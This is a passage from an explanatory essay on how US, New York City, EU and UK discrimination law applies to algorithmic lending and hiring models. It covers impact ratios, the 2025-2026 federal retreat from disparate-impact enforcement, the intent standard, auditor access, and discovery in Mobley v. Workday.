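Rule 2 is disparate treatment because it uses an applicant's group to decide whether income or tenure counts. It has no disparate impact, since the approval rates match. Rule 1 doesn't use group, but if 40 of 100 people in one group and 50 of 100 in the other have a steady income, its impact ratio is 0.8 and someone could challenge it for its effects. In this case, a parity test would flag Rule 1 and pass Rule 2, and a matched-pair test would do the opposite.

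### The three steps of an impact claim

A gap in rates only opens the case. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
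3. The worker shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, an auditor needs data on decisions and group membership, and a way to show that the gap comes from the practice rather than from who applied. The statute lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts, and a worker might well argue that this is true of a neural network. For the second step, the auditor needs records of people's later performance to check that the model's scores predict it.

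The third step requires an alternative model. Underspecification helps the person suing, because an equally accurate model with less disparate impact may exist. If 50 people in each loan group had long tenure, and tenure predicted repayment as well as income did, a lender could approve loans based on tenure instead of income and raise the impact ratio from 0.8 to 1. But finding such a model usually requires the training data, which the person suing seldom has.

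### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a rule based on outcome rates. It applies to automated tools that help decide whom to hire or promote. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

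The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects one group at 40% of another group's rate complies by publishing that figure, although the figure may help someone who sues under another law. The audit also doesn't cover whether the people selected could do the job, or which features the tool used. The calculation leaves out age and disability.

Many tools may also fall outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer who gives the score the same weight as an interview could therefore argue that the law does not apply.

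In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about such tools, and 75% never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential ones in the same audits. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration would at least let an official see how a tool responds to an application, which a table of ratios can't show.

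### Federal agencies abandon impact claims

While New York was requiring companies to measure effects, the federal government decided to stop pursuing them. Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law to the extent that it includes disparate-impact liability. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the changes since then have come through regulations, legal opinions and decisions about which cases to bring.

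In credit, the main change was a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule issued in April 2026, which took effect on July 21, 2026. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had said that Congress intended an "effects test" for judging creditworthiness. The rule removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, stresses that lenders still may not use neutral criteria as intentional proxies.

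The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed on August 7, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* says that the agency will no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context, though it will still pursue disparate treatment in lending. The commissioners approved the statement 2–0. The FTC also changed some obligations in earlier settlements that had rested on statistical evidence of impact.

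In employment, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has stopped investigating disparate impact complaints, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80% rule and tell employers how to validate a test. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The National Law Review also reported the commission's statement that the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies read the guidelines.

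Impact claims survive in several places:

| Area | Where impact claims stand |
|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII still provides for them, and workers can sue |
| Housing and mortgages | The Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015; the federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them |
| Other credit | Regulation B now denies that federal credit law allows them; a pending lawsuit asks a court to strike down the change |
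| State law | Varies; California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong credit discrimination statutes |

Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the Justice Department's opinion leaves the employment statute and the private right to sue in place. The entries on housing, credit and the states come from *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical guide by the National Consumer Law Center. A mortgage lender or a national employer therefore still has reason to measure rates.

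### The case for and against judging effects

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is that impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city could keep the results and risk an impact claim, or discard them because of the race of those who passed. It discarded them, and in 2009 the Supreme Court held that doing so was unlawful. The office concludes that impact should count only as evidence that somebody probably discriminated on purpose. It would also presume that tests and background checks are related to the job, which would make the second step much easier for employers.

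The FTC adds that almost every criterion affects some group more than another, so officials can choose whom to pursue. It also distrusts the measurements. When lenders have no record of race, investigators often estimate it from surname and address, and the FTC cites criticism that this method has high error rates for racial minorities. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a probe, because an auditor also has to train the probe on people's recorded or estimated race.

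NCLC replies that regulators and courts accepted impact claims in credit for 50 years under administrations of both parties, and that Congress had *Griggs*, the diploma case, in mind when it expanded the Act in 1976. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that committee reports are not law and that no appeals court has squarely upheld such a claim under the Act. Rohit Chopra, a former FTC commissioner, made the more practical argument that direct evidence of racist intent is hard to uncover. The FTC's statement quotes him in order to disagree. EEOC Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected to the policy change, pointing to the biases that AI hiring tools can contain. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, argues that the order misunderstands the law.

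Research on models partly supports both sides. Networks trained to equalise approval rates often learned to use sex or a proxy for it, which is close to what the Office of Legal Counsel fears employers will do. But models also pick up proxies that nobody chose, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination may leave no one to hold responsible.

### Whose intention counts

A law about the grounds of a decision does, to some extent, make a model's internal computation more relevant. But under the reading of "because of" in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), a creditor did not discriminate because of race if an applicant of another race would have received the same answer. An auditor can often check this with a matched-pair test, without examining the model's internal computation. Rule 4 would pass because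 its two calculations never lead to different decisions.

Inspecting a model's internals helps more when the input data has no column for race or sex but the model may have inferred it, because an auditor can edit the attribute where the model encodes it, as Karvonen and Marks did.

The same opinion, however, says that the attribute must be "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision". American law attributes intentions to people and organisations, and a model is neither. Finding that a network uses sex doesn't show that anyone at the bank meant it to. Under the opinion, a creditor does discriminate intentionally if it picks a neutral feature because that feature tracks a protected one. Its example from employment is a company that targets workers by pension status on the assumption that they are older. To prove this kind of intent behind a model, an investigator would want to know who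 chose the features, what the developers wrote to each other about them, and what they set the training program to optimise.

Those records could also count against a developer who was trying to be fair. A penalty for unequal approval rates in the training code is clearer evidence of purpose than any circuit in the model. The office's opinion on Title VII treats even neutral steps as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer who trains a model for demographic parity to avoid a disparate-impact claim could therefore face a disparate-treatment claim.

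The new Regulation B covers proxies only if someone "designed or applied" them with the intention of helping or harming people because of a protected attribute, so it doesn't cover accidental ones. Suppose a lender's network reconstructs sex from shopping habits and lowers women's scores without anyone at the bank knowing. If an auditor then tells the bank and the bank keeps the model, its legal position is worse, but perhaps not enough to make it liable. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy would disadvantage women was not the same as adopting it for that reason. A woman could answer that this bank knows its model lowers her score because she is a woman, which is more than knowing about a side effect. A court might accept that argument, but a lender who fears that outcome has a reason not to inspect the model at all.

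One provision of the credit statute avoids the problem by regulating the score directly, so nobody has to establish what the lender was thinking. A lender may use age in a statistically derived scoring system as long as the system does not assign an elderly applicant's age "a negative factor or value". On a paper scorecard, anyone can check this by reading the points. In a neural network, a higher age might raise the score for one record and lower it for another, so an auditor would have to change the age in many records and compare the scores, or prove a bound on the effect of age that holds for all records.

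### Direct discrimination without intent

European and British law separate direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A company can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, but it can rarely justify direct discrimination. Direct discrimination does not require an intention to discriminate.

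The standard British example is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim for free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she got in free and he had to pay. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated by sex, because the pension age itself differed by sex.

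Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth apply this reasoning to machine learning in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023). They argue that lawyers have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination, and that some of it is direct. If they are right, a bank could be liable for the network that reconstructs sex from shopping habits, even though nobody knew it did so.

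Evidence from inside the model would then matter more than it does under an American intent standard, because it concerns the ground of the decision and nobody has to connect it to a state of mind. But it is hard to decide when a proxy is inseparable from a protected characteristic. For people aged 60 to 64, pension age matched sex exactly. Even the signal for sex in the network that rated photographs as "attractive" was not an exact match, and most proxies in lending would be much weaker. A court would have to decide how closely a proxy must match the characteristic, and whether to judge the internal signal or the ordinary features that feed it. A feature that merely correlates with sex would normally lead to a claim of indirect discrimination, for which an auditor would again have to compare rates across groups.

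The EU's AI Act also gives companies duties that apply before anyone sues. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Among other things, providers of these systems must examine the training data for possible biases. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

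### How much access an auditor should have

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors need more than query access. Access to the weights lets auditors search for failures much more efficiently, trace a failure to its source, and retrain the model to see what it can do. They also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data, code and the developer's own test results. In an American disparate treatment case, this material might be more useful than the weights because it records what people knew and wanted.

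In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur treat query access as the minimum every auditor should get, partly because it protects trade secrets and personal data and is easier to standardise. To decide when more access is justified, they describe an audit as a hypothesis test and compare it with legal procedure. The auditor states a claim about the model, such as that it complies with a given rule, and asks what evidence would be enough to reject it. If answers to queries could settle the claim, the auditor has little reason to demand the model's weights.

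The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. An auditor checking that a lender's approval rates differ by less than five points gains almost nothing from the weights. But queries alone are usually too slow to establish that no possible applicant would get a different decision in the other group. The papers mainly disagree about who has to justify the level of access. Under Cen and Alur's approach, the auditor must say why queries are not enough, and an auditor who has seen only outputs may not know what to ask for. The portable X-ray machine's marker is an example, since nobody would request the weights to look for a fault that had not yet caused a gap.

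The AI Act is closer to Cen and Alur. It gives the authorities who supervise high-risk systems access to documentation and training data, but they can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Source code alone reveals little about a trained network, because what the network learns is stored in its weights.

### What the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* obtained

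People who sue often get much less information than any of these authors recommend. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software is more likely to reject people who are African American, disabled or over 40. One of its features scores how well an applicant's skills match a job. The plaintiffs asked the federal court in Northern California for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for data on people who had applied through its customers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's ruling of May 29, 2026.

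The judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias tests. She held that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose of the testing was to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but she held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege.

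The judge also denied the plaintiffs' request for applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain it from its customers on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work this out together. Without applicant data from either Workday or those customers, the plaintiffs can't calculate the customers' selection rates, which even the simplest parity test requires.

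The plaintiffs did win access to the reports Workday files with the government on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the judge found the reports relevant to whether it knew of possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for the tests because they count only the people a company employs, by job category, race and sex. They omit everyone the software turned away, and they can't be used to separate the software's effect from the effects of recruiters, interviews and people's decisions about where to apply.

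Under the ruling, privilege covers what Workday's lawyers did but does not protect the software itself from testing. An expert for the plaintiffs who gained access to the tool could run matched pairs on it and report the results. But the ruling gives companies a clear incentive to put their bias testing under the direction of lawyers in order to keep it privileged, as Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend. A company that does this can learn by any method whether its model depends on race, and keep the answer from the people the model rejected. New York's law, by contrast, requires an employer to publish its ratios whatever they are.

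Outsiders may also soon have fewer public records to work with. In May 2026, the CFPB dropped loan prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting workforce reports like those the judge ordered Workday to hand over.
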